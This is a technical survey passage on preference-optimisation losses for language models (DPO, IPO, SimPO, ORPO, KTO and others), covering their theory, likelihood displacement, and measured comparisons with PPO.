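$$\nabla L_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sigma\bigl(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\bigr)\bigl(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

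Each gradient step pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the dispreferred one down. The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ is the probability, under the implicit reward, that the dispreferred response would be chosen, so pairs that the model ranks wrongly get more weight. At the start, the model equals the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5.

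This weight stops training at the right place. Once C's implicit reward exceeds A's by 2, a pair that C won has a weight of 0.12 and a pair that A won has a weight of 0.88. C wins 88% of the time, so the many small updates in its favour balance the few large ones against it. *Direct Preference Optimization* reports that a simpler version without the weight could make a model degenerate.

### The first experiments

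The 2023 experiments used models with up to 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. People preferred DPO to PPO in 58% of direct comparisons. On film reviews, where a classifier supplied the true reward, DPO achieved more reward than PPO at every distance from the reference model. On dialogue, DPO matched or beat the best of 128 samples as chosen by a reward model, but there was no working PPO model to compare with. These results were encouraging because DPO had almost no tuning.

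### Choices that no reward can explain

The proof that DPO and RLHF share an optimum makes four assumptions, each of which has drawn objections: people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the network can express the optimal policy, the preference pairs cover every response that matters, and training fully minimises the loss.

People's choices need not follow the Bradley–Terry model. If they chose B over A, C over B and A over C, each 60% of the time, no set of rewards would fit exactly. With equal numbers of comparisons, the best fit gives all three the same reward, and DPO leaves the reference model unchanged. A reward model fitted to the same pairs would also give them equal rewards. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, note that the optima of DPO and RLHF coincide under more general conditions than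 the Bradley–Terry model. So a bad fit is a problem for both methods.

A single choice does not show how strong a preference is, so the Bradley–Terry model also needs repeated labels or a network that generalises from similar pairs. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) suggests asking annotators which of two preferences is stronger, then using a loss that favours a larger implicit reward gap for the stronger one. In tests with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with existing scores used in place of annotators' answers, one version predicted held-out preferences about 8 percentage points more accurately than the nearest baseline. Part of that gain came from trading accuracy on strong preferences for accuracy on weak ones, and a version that was less accurate overall produced better text.

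### Pairs that always get the same label

Suppose the data contain one comparison of C with A, which C won. The loss depends on how far training has moved the log-odds between them:

$$h=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(C)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(C)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}, \qquad L=\log\bigl(1+e^{-\beta h}\bigr).$$

The loss keeps falling as $h$ grows and has no minimum. In the limit, A's probability is zero for any value of beta. Azar and colleagues explain that the Bradley–Terry model needs an infinite reward gap to account for a preference that never varies, which no finite penalty can offset.

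Such pairs are common because most datasets have few labels per pair. In the example, where each rater has an 88% chance of choosing C over A, five independent raters would all choose C 53% of the time. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that some public datasets have only two responses and one label for each prompt. In that case, the minimisers of the DPO loss do not depend on the reference model at any positive beta.

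RLHF has the same problem in principle, since the reward model's loss also keeps falling as the gap grows. Azar and colleagues argue that in practice developers regularise the reward model, so it underfits and its rewards stay finite. If the reward gap stops growing at 3, the optimal odds of C to A are 8.0 at beta = 1 and 0.73 at beta = 5, so beta still matters. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) likewise describes the learned reward model as an important source of regularisation that DPO gives up.

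Azar's team proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the unbounded reward with the average rate at which a response wins against others from the dataset. This rate is always between 0 and 1. For a labelled pair, the loss becomes

$$L_{\text{IPO}}=\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

The squared loss rises again once $h$ exceeds $1/(2\beta)$, so $h$ stops at that value for a pair that always gets the same label. At $\beta = 1$, the odds of C to A rise from 0.40 to 0.66, which still leaves C less likely than A. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) describes this limitation, in which the fixed margin may be too small to correct a wrong ranking in the reference model. Correcting the ranking of C and A would take a $\beta$ below about 0.55.

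IPO's beta has a different scale from DPO's. With pairs sampled from the reference model and the usual choice rates, IPO's target for A, B and C is 0.427, 0.317 and 0.256 at beta = 1. At beta = 0.2 it is 0.173, 0.303 and 0.524, close to DPO's target at beta = 1. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that the IPO optimum also depends on how the compared responses were sampled. If 80% of them were A, 15% B and 5% C, the target at beta = 0.2 would shift to 0.175, 0.326 and 0.499. DPO's target would stay the same, because a response's reward under Bradley–Terry does not depend on which responses it is compared with.

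### Policies that the network cannot express

The tilted distribution is optimal among all possible policies, but a network has far fewer parameters than there are prompts and responses, so it cannot set every probability independently. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then finds the closest implicit reward that the network can express. The measure of closeness weights each pair by its number of comparisons, so the result depends on which pairs people happened to compare.

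They construct a case with three responses and a policy that has a single parameter $\theta$. The probabilities are proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, for responses with rewards of 1, 2 and 0. Raising the first probability therefore lowers the second. If nearly all comparisons are between the responses with rewards 1 and 0, DPO sets $\theta$ to fit those comparisons. At beta = 1 the results are:

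| | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Reward 0 | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| RLHF with the true rewards | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 1.42 |

In this example, DPO makes the best response the least likely and lowers the mean reward, even with unlimited labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model. RLHF avoids the error because its reward model can learn all three rewards separately, and its second stage then searches for the best policy the network can express. Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds auxiliary variables to the loss to give the implicit rewards more freedom to fit the data.

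A one-parameter policy is an extreme case, and the example does not show how often large language models fail this way. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) proves that exact DPO and exact RLHF perform equally well when the networks can express both the true reward and the optimal policy. The two methods can differ when the policy network is too weak to express the optimal policy. In practice, it therefore matters whether the optimal policy is harder to represent than the reward. A larger network reduces this concern but does not remove it.

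### Responses missing from the pairs

If no recorded pair includes C, minimizing the DPO loss sets the odds of B to A at 1.63, but the loss is the same whether C has a probability of 0.01 or 0.99. An RLHF reward model would also have no data on C and would have to extrapolate its reward. But the KL penalty in RLHF applies to everything the policy generates, including C. If the reward model assigned C a reward of 0.5, the optimal policy at beta = 1 would give C a probability of 0.20.

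Gopalan and colleagues describe a related argument from 2024, in which Yuda Song and colleagues say that an implicit reward can be very close to the true reward while its policy is far from the reference model. Gopalan and colleagues reply that it is unclear whether DPO training would ever produce such a reward.

People can cover the responses without comparing every pair. If they compare A with B and B with C, and each gap is 1, then the gap between A and C is 2. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states the condition that the comparisons for each prompt must form a connected graph. Given enough labels, how often each response appears in the data doesn't affect the target of DPO, but it does change the target of reward weighting.

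For long text, however, the data usually contain only two of the many possible responses to a prompt. Even when the network fits the pair perfectly, the loss does not determine how the remaining probability is distributed among the other responses. The probabilities of both recorded responses can even fall, a problem known as likelihood displacement. *Direct Preference Optimization* recommends using the model that wrote the pairs as the reference model. If that model is unavailable, the paper recommends fine-tuning a reference model on the preferred responses, which reduces the mismatch between the two models but does not supply the missing comparisons.

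### Training that stops early

If each pair has only one label, a model that fully minimised the DPO loss would not depend on the reference model. In practice, DPO models resemble their reference models, and more so when beta is larger. Hu and colleagues attribute this to constraints on training, such as early stopping and weight decay, which keeps the parameters small.

The gradient shows why beta still matters when training stops early. A pair's weight falls to 0.01 when $\beta h$ reaches 4.6, by which point the odds have changed by a factor of about 100 at beta = 1 and about $10^{20}$ at beta = 0.1. A larger beta therefore slows the drift away from the reference model sooner, even though it does not change where the model would eventually end up.

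This means the equivalence describes practice less accurately. If developers minimise the loss fully on such data, the KL penalty that RLHF was supposed to impose has no effect on the result. If they stop early, the result depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, which the theorem doesn't cover. Many labels per pair would remove the conflict, and IPO avoids the infinite margins. Still, most DPO training relies on early stopping for part of the restraint that beta provides in the derivation.

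### Objections to the shared optimum

Yang and colleagues propose that the equivalence also requires the RLHF optimum to give the preferred response in each pair a higher probability than the dispreferred one. This condition fails when the reference model strongly favours the dispreferred response and beta is large. In the running example at beta = 3, the target probabilities are 0.382, 0.320 and 0.298, so A remains the most likely response although people prefer C to A 88% of the time.

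But both methods share this optimum. Yang and colleagues' formulas for the optimal policy and the choice probabilities hold whichever response ranks higher. Their condition concerns whether the shared optimum has the ranking we want, not whether DPO and RLHF agree. They also argue that DPO can get stuck near a wrong ranking because its gradients are weak. Gradients weaken as a pair's margin grows, but every pair starts with a gradient weight of 0.5, however wrong the reference model is.

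The concern about ranking still matters in practice. Yang and colleagues' method, constrained preference optimization, adds a margin to the DPO loss to push preferred responses ahead. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it won 32.6% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user questions, against 28.9% for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, another conversation test, the length-corrected score rose less, from 25.1% with DPO to 26.6%. A lower beta would also correct the ranking in the example, but it would let the model move further from the reference model.

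Hu and colleagues object that DPO changes models that are already good. They want the odds between two responses to equal the odds that people prefer one to the other, which gives probabilities of 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665 in the example. If the reference model already had these probabilities, DPO at beta = 1 would move it to 0.016, 0.117 and 0.867. They prove that, under mild assumptions, neither DPO nor IPO can move a model towards a policy that matches preferences in this way on some prompts without moving it away on prompts where it already matched. RLHF with the same rewards would make the same change, because it aims for higher reward rather than agreement with choice rates. Getting a model to reflect the spread of human preferences therefore requires a different objective, whichever algorithm is used.

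### Pairs and contrasts instead of ratings and labels

Conditional training needs a rating for each response, while DPO needs two responses to the same prompt and a judgement between them. We could convert the pairs into labels by marking each winner "good" and each loser "bad". If the pairs were sampled from the reference model, with a coin toss to decide between identical responses, the target for "good" in the running example would be 0.35, 0.34 and 0.30, whereas DPO's target from the same comparisons is 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529 at beta = 1. The labels don't record which response each one was compared with, so a win by A over another A counts as much as a win by C over B. In the 2023 experiments, fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone similarly brought no significant improvement on summaries.

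Conditional training and DPO also use bad responses differently. Conditional training raises the probability of a bad response when the "bad" token precedes it, and relies on the token to keep that behaviour separate. DPO has no such token and lowers the probability of the bad response relative to the good one for the same prompt. Its loss depends only on that relative probability, so halving both responses' probabilities would leave it unchanged but raise the language-model loss on each by 0.69.

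In DPO, the developer chooses beta for training, and the trained model has one distribution for each prompt. A reward-conditioned model learns a distribution for every rating in its data, so its user can ask for a different rating or mix several without retraining. The user can also request bad text, which a DPO model has no control token for.

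## What preference losses do to probabilities, and the language-model term added to them

Because the DPO loss depends only on relative probabilities, it can fall even as the preferred response becomes less likely. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −10 and the dispreferred one −12, and training moves them to −14 and −30. At beta = 0.1,

$$\beta h = 0.1\,\bigl[(-14+10)-(-30+12)\bigr] = 1.4, \qquad L_{\text{DPO}}=\log(1+e^{-1.4})=0.220.$$

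The preferred response is now about 55 times less likely than before training, even though the loss has fallen from 0.693, which makes training appear successful. The loss fell because the probability of the dispreferred response dropped by a much larger factor. The probability that both lost has gone to responses outside the pair.

In the running example, probability can move to an added fourth response, D, which never appears in the data and has a reference probability of 0.001. Starting from DPO's target at beta = 1, we can halve the probabilities of A, B and C and give the rest to D, which makes the four probabilities 0.09, 0.15, 0.26 and 0.50. The DPO loss stays the same because the odds within each recorded pair do not change. If D's reward is 0, the RLHF objective falls from 1.03 to −2.25, mostly because of the KL penalty for raising D so far above its reference probability.

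### Likelihood displacement

Several research groups noticed in 2024 that preferred responses often become less likely during preference training. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*. By their definition, it occurs when training reduces both the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred responses.

Such a fall isn't always a fault, since even the ideal target in the running example makes B slightly less likely, although B usually beats A. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the probability goes to responses about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

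They produced both kinds in a very small experiment. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to agree or disagree with a single token. They first fine-tuned the models on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on one prompt. The table shows the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts:

| Model | Preferred | Dispreferred | Probability of the preferred token | Some tokens that gained |
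|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

Earlier work attributed displacement to limited model capacity, long responses, large datasets or the preceding fine-tuning. None of these is necessary, since displacement also occurred with a single prompt and one-token responses, and in models trained without that fine-tuning. Using IPO instead of DPO gave similar results.

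Razin and colleagues' explanation starts from how a model computes logits, which is by multiplying a hidden vector representing the text so far by a fixed-length vector for each token. A DPO step shifts the hidden vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the dispreferred token's vector. This also raises the logit of any other token whose vector points in that direction.

For a simplified case, let each token's vector be a single number that measures how affirmative it is, with −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +1 for "Yes". Preferring "No" to "Never" means moving in the direction −1 − (−2) = +1, which is towards "Yes". If the hidden value moves by 2, the three logits change by −4, −2 and +2. Starting from probabilities of 0.15 for "Never", 0.80 for "No" and 0.05 for "Yes", the model ends with 0.006, 0.225 and 0.769. The odds of "No" against "Never" have risen from 5 to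 39, as the label required, but the usual answer is now "Yes". (Real training also changes the token vectors, which partly counteracts this.)

For longer responses, similar hidden vectors cause the same problem. If $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the sums of the hidden vectors over the preferred and the dispreferred response, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\text{CHES}=\langle H^+,H^-\rangle-\lVert H^+\rVert^2.$$

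Razin's team ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, by this score and trained on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. Preferred responses lost more probability as the score rose, while those in the lowest-scoring groups gained probability. The number of edits separating two responses, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict displacement.

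### Refusals that turn into compliance

Displacement can undo the behaviour that developers are training for. Razin and colleagues tried to increase refusals in two models that already refused most unsafe requests. For each prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, each model wrote two responses, and a judge model marked refusals as better. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so a separate reward model chose between them.

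After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. The models had received no helpfulness training that could explain the change. When both responses in a pair are refusals, DPO lowers the probability of many ways of refusing, and some of that probability goes to compliance. Training separately on pairs of harmful answers also lowered refusal rates.

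The problem disappeared when the team trained only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length. Most of these pairs contained one refusal and one compliant answer. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but the decline returned when the team kept more. This filtering discards most of the data, but the discarded comparisons between two refusals provided little information about whether to refuse. Razin and colleagues also note that DPO has improved general instruction following in many projects, so displacement may often be benign there.

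Later work has extended this diagnosis. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes how updating one response also affects others with a similar meaning. Lan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, gives the example of two good responses with rewards of 0.95 and 0.91. DPO treats the second simply as the loser, and training tends to lower the probability of both. In vision-language models, *ACPO* (2026) found that the implicit reward of preferred responses rose at first but fell markedly after step 1,000. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) still cites Razin's refusal results and the link with similar pairs as a reason to develop new training methods.

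### Adding the language-model loss

The most common repair adds the ordinary loss on the preferred response, with a weight $\alpha$:

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x).$$

In the first example above, the fall from −10 to −14 now adds $4\alpha$ to the combined loss. With $\alpha=0.2$, that loss would be higher after training than before. Moving half of the probability to D, which doesn't change the preference loss, adds $0.69\alpha$ per pair to the combined loss.

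The added term also changes what the model is aiming at, because on its own it would teach the model to imitate the winners. If people compare responses sampled from the reference model in the running example, A wins often simply because it is common. At beta = 1 the targets are:

| Weight of the added term | Target for A, B, C | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18, 0.29, 0.53 | 1.35 |
| 0.1 | 0.22, 0.33, 0.45 | 1.24 |
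| 1 | 0.30, 0.35, 0.35 | 1.04 |

A weight large enough to prevent displacement may therefore give up much of what the comparisons contribute.

The idea is as old as DPO. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, combined a margin loss with the language-model loss on a target response $y_{\text{ref}}$:

$$L_{\text{SLiC-HF}}=\max\bigl(0,\;\delta-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\bigr)-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{ref}}\mid x).$$

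The first term is zero once the preferred response's log-probability exceeds the other's by at least $\delta$. Zhao's team used $\delta=1$, so a pair with log-probabilities of −10 and −12 would need no further separation. The second term, whose target is either the original fine-tuning example or the best of several samples, keeps the model near its starting point without a copy of the reference model in memory. In the team's earlier tests, it worked about as well as a KL penalty.

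For Reddit summaries, a ranking model preferred the fine-tuned model's output to human-written summaries 45% of the time. Further fine-tuning on the preferred responses raised this to 52%, and SLiC-HF on the stored pairs raised it to 83%. The team used the same ranking model to decide when to stop training. The language-model term did not prevent the summaries from getting longer during training on stored pairs, but training converged reliably when the pairs came from the model's own samples.

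CPO, contrastive preference optimization, applies the logistic loss of DPO to the model's own log-probabilities and adds the same kind of term:

$$L_{\text{CPO}}=-\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\bigr)-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x).$$

Dropping the reference model saves memory and computation, but it removes the reference probabilities from the target. Without the language-model term, the target at beta = 1 would match people's choice rates, as Hu and colleagues want, regardless of how common each response was before training. For real text, the language-model term has to preserve fluency and everything else that the reference probabilities encode.

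Evidence on whether the term improves reasoning is mixed. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) added it to DPO on the GSM8K mathematics problems. Without the term, the log-probability of preferred solutions fell during training, especially in a model that had first learned to imitate them; adding it made the log-probability rise, and test accuracy was higher. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) reports that adding the term made its mathematics agents worse. The term raised the log-probabilities of both preferred and dispreferred solutions, and the researchers suspect that it made the output less varied over repeated rounds of training.

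Razin and colleagues found that the language-model term also prevented refusal rates from falling, but that filtering the pairs by CHES score raised those rates more. Changing the data can address the cause of harmful updates, whereas the added term has to counteract them.

### Penalising only a fall

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, penalises the model only if the preferred response becomes less likely than under the reference model. With $h$ as the change in log-odds between the two responses, its loss is

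$$L_{\text{DPOP}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[h-\lambda\max\!\left(0,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}\right)\right]\right).$$

In the first example, $h$ is 14 and the preferred response's log-probability has fallen by 4. With $\lambda=5$, the expression in square brackets is 14 − 20 = −6. The loss is then 1.04, so the change that lowered the DPO loss raises this one.

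If the preferred response's probability is at or above its reference value, the penalty is zero and the loss is identical to DPO's. The penalty is therefore more selective than the language-model term, which pushes the preferred response's probability up whenever it is below 1. But the penalty still requires the reference model, and it also counteracts decreases that should happen, such as the fall in B's probability in the running example.

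Newer methods treat the two responses asymmetrically in other ways. *ACPO* constrains the update so that it acts mostly on the dispreferred response, and in its experiments the implicit reward of the preferred response stayed roughly steady. Lan's method, MaPPO, uses prior estimates of reward to reweight the dispreferred response, so one that is almost as good as the preferred response is not treated like a bad one. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes the derivation of DPO by replacing its KL divergence.

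### ORPO

Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) combines fine-tuning and preference training in one loss, with no reference model. It uses the average probability per token, $p_\theta(y\mid x)=\exp\bigl(\tfrac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\bigr)$, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens:

$$L_{\text{ORPO}}=-\log p_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{1-p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{1-p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

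*ORPO* (2024) introduced a loss with two terms. The first is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred response, averaged over its tokens. The second compares the odds of the preferred and dispreferred responses instead of their probabilities. The paper argues that a probability ratio would suppress the dispreferred response too strongly in a model that is still learning the task.

If the preferred response has an average token probability of 0.8 and the loss requires a margin of 2, the dispreferred response's average must fall to 0.11 with a probability ratio, but only to 0.35 with an odds ratio. Because the odds ratio pushes the dispreferred response down less, ORPO relies more on imitating the preferred responses and so depends heavily on their quality. It needs no separate fine-tuning stage, but Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, obtained better results with ORPO when they started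 it from a fine-tuned model.

### SimPO

Meng and colleagues' own method, SimPO, drops both the reference model and the language-model term:

$$L_{\text{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right).$$

Dividing by length matters because a longer response usually has a lower total log-probability. Suppose a preferred response has 100 tokens and a dispreferred one has 50, each with an average log-probability of −1 per token. Their totals are −100 and −50. Without a reference model, a loss on the totals would be large and would push up the probability of the long response, while SimPO compares the averages, which are equal. The margin $\gamma$ then requires the preferred response to lead by a set amount.

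SimPO also addresses a mismatch in DPO between implicit reward and average log-probability. In almost half of the training pairs that a DPO model ranked correctly by implicit reward, the preferred response had the lower average log-probability. This can happen when the reference model strongly favoured the other response. SimPO compares the average log-probabilities themselves, which are more directly related to how the model generates text.

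On AlpacaEval 2, removing SimPO's length normalisation lowered a Mistral model's length-corrected score from 21.5% to 11.9%, and setting the margin to zero lowered it to 16.8%. Without normalisation, the model wrote long, repetitive text. SimPO reduced training time by about 20% and peak memory by about 10% compared with a standard DPO implementation, though DPO would get much of that memory saving if the reference probabilities were computed in advance.

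SimPO does not prevent displacement, because its loss still depends on the difference between two average log-probabilities, and lowering both equally leaves the loss unchanged. Meng and colleagues found that as they raised the margin, the likelihood of preferred responses fell, while output quality first improved and then declined. They saw no collapse with well-chosen settings, which they attributed partly to a small learning rate and varied data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that SimPO can be less stable than DPO when training is aggressive.

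### KTO and single labels

The methods above need pairs. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based on a psychological theory of how people value gains and losses, needs only a "good" or "bad" label on each response. It can therefore use the same data as conditional training. With $r_\theta=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, the loss for one response is

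$$L_{\text{KTO}}=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\bigl[1-\sigma(\beta(r_\theta-z_0))\bigr] & \text{if } y \text{ is good},\\[2pt] \lambda_U\bigl[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-r_\theta))\bigr] & \text{if } y \text{ is bad}.\end{cases}$$

The reference point $z_0$ estimates the KL divergence of the model from the reference model, using prompts paired with responses to other prompts in the same batch. If the model makes a response more likely through a change that also affects unrelated text, $z_0$ rises and cancels some of the gain. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ can compensate for a shortage of good or bad examples.

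KTO gives each response its own loss, so a fall in a good response's probability raises the loss on that response. The total loss can still fall if the loss on the bad response drops by more. In the first example, with $z_0=0$ and both weights at 1, the loss on the good response rises from 0.50 to 0.60, but the loss on the bad one drops from 0.50 to 0.14. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that both kinds of response can lose probability if the learning rate is too high.

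On cleanly labelled data in the running example, KTO at beta = 1 has the same target as filtering and conditional training: probability 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C. With noisy labels, the targets can differ. If a response is labelled good with probability $p$, its average KTO loss with equal weights is $p+(1-2p)\,\sigma(\beta(r_\theta-z_0))$. Training therefore raises the probability of responses labelled good more than half the time and lowers the probability of those labelled bad more than half the time. If a labeller calls A, B and C good in 27%, 50% and 73% of cases, KTO's target is to answer C every time, whereas conditional training's target is 0.31 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.34 for C.

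This tendency to follow the majority helps when labels are mistaken. KTO's gradient nearly vanishes for a response labelled good that the model scores very low, while DPO gives its largest weights to pairs that the model ranks in the opposite order to their labels. But KTO may also ignore difficult examples whose labels are correct.

Ethayarajh's team compared several losses on models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, using GPT-4 as judge. DPO did at least as well as conditional training and SLiC-HF at every size, but the differences were statistically significant only at 13 billion parameters and above. KTO matched or exceeded DPO. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, KTO still did better than DPO after the team discarded 90% of the good responses and gave the rest more weight.

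### How the losses compare

Meng and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of these losses and tuned each method's settings. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 against GPT-4 Turbo, which was also the judge. "Base" models had only ordinary fine-tuning on public data before preference training, while "Instruct" models had already gone through their developers' instruction tuning.

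| Method | Mistral 7B Base | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B Base | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4% | 17.1% | 6.2% | 26.0% |
| SLiC-HF | 10.9% | 24.1% | 12.3% | 26.9% |
| CPO | 9.8% | 23.8% | 10.8% | 28.9% |
| ORPO | 14.7% | 24.5% | 12.2% | 28.5% |
| IPO | 11.8% | 20.3% | 14.4% | 35.6% |
| KTO | 13.1% | 24.5% | 14.2% | 33.1% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% | 18.2% | 40.3% |
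| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% | 22.0% | 44.7% |

All three losses with a language-model term scored below DPO in every column, so preventing displacement evidently does not guarantee better answers, at least in ordinary conversation. The ranking also depends on the test. With the Mistral Instruct model, CPO beat SimPO on Arena-Hard by 22.6% to 21.0%, but CPO's answers were about 50% longer on average, and the test did not correct for length.

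KTO's position conflicts with its inventors' results. In their tests on a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, KTO scored 53.5% on GSM8K, compared with 40.0% for DPO and 36.5% for ORPO. Different losses may work better for mathematics and for conversation, but tuning could also explain part of the disagreement. Ethayarajh's team mostly used DPO's default learning rate for every method. They later found that KTO works best with a rate 2 to 10 times as high, so using the same rate for every method does not make a comparison fair.

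Both comparisons date from 2024, and in each, the inventors' own method ranked first. More recent results do not settle the ranking. Lan reports in 2026 that adding MaPPO improves DPO, IPO, CPO and SimPO, which suggests that all four can still be improved but does not show which is best under equal tuning. DPO is a reasonable default for paired data, and KTO is the natural choice when only single labels exist. For safety training, the refusal experiments support checking the pairs and measuring the model's behaviour after training more strongly than they support any particular loss.

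## Measured comparisons with reinforcement learning

DPO and RLHF have the same optimum in theory, so measurements have to show what real training loses without a sampling loop. A contest between DPO and PPO cannot answer this alone, because the two methods differ in their loss, in the source of the responses and in the source of the judgements:

| Method | Loss | Responses come from | Judgements come from |
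|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Pairwise | A fixed dataset | Stored labels |
| Semi-online DPO | Pairwise | A copy of the model, refreshed at intervals | A reward model or checker |
| Online DPO | Pairwise | The current model | A reward model or checker |
| PPO and GRPO | Policy gradient | The current or a very recent model | A reward model or checker |

When the grader is the same, comparing online DPO with GRPO isolates the effect of the loss, and comparing offline with online DPO isolates the effect of where the responses come from.

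### DPO against PPO in 2024

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) found the largest gaps between DPO and PPO. They trained Llama 2 models on conversation and safety data, and a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama on programming problems. For iterative DPO, they sampled new responses between rounds and labelled them with a reward model or test cases.

| Task and measure | Fine-tuned model | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
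|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safety, share of safe answers | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| APPS programming problems, easiest level | 38.6% | Not tested | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContests programming problems | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

On conversation tasks, GPT-4 rated PPO's answers better than DPO's in 42% of cases and DPO's better in 30%. The gap on programming is much wider. After one pass through the CodeContests pairs, the DPO model wrote meaningless fragments of code. This could be an extreme case of likelihood displacement, but the experiment does not establish the cause.

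DPO at first produced safe answers only 55.4% of the time. Fine-tuning the reference model on safe answers from the dataset raised this to 71.8%, and removing pairs in which both answers were unsafe raised it to 80.8%. Also removing pairs in which both answers were safe raised it to 95.8% but made the model much less helpful. PPO reached 99.5% without any of these steps. Iterative DPO was as safe as PPO but clearly less helpful.

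PPO also needed adjustments to work well. With a batch size of 64, it solved only 18.0% of the easiest APPS problems, less than half as many as the model it started from. Normalising the advantages raised the score to 38.1%, larger batches to 42.3%, and a slowly moving reference model to 44.4%. These changes added 26 points, more than the final 10-point gap between PPO and iterative DPO, so PPO without them would have scored below iterative DPO. Model size also mattered, since PPO did not improve on fine-tuning when the model was the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama.

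Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found a much smaller advantage for PPO. They started from Tülu 2, a fine-tuned Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, and averaged scores over six benchmark categories. DPO trained directly on labelled pairs, while PPO used a reward model trained on the same pairs.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
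| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO outscored DPO on every dataset where the two were compared, by a statistically significant average of 0.7 points. The choice of data mattered far more. Across 14 preference datasets, DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 for Tülu 2 before preference training.

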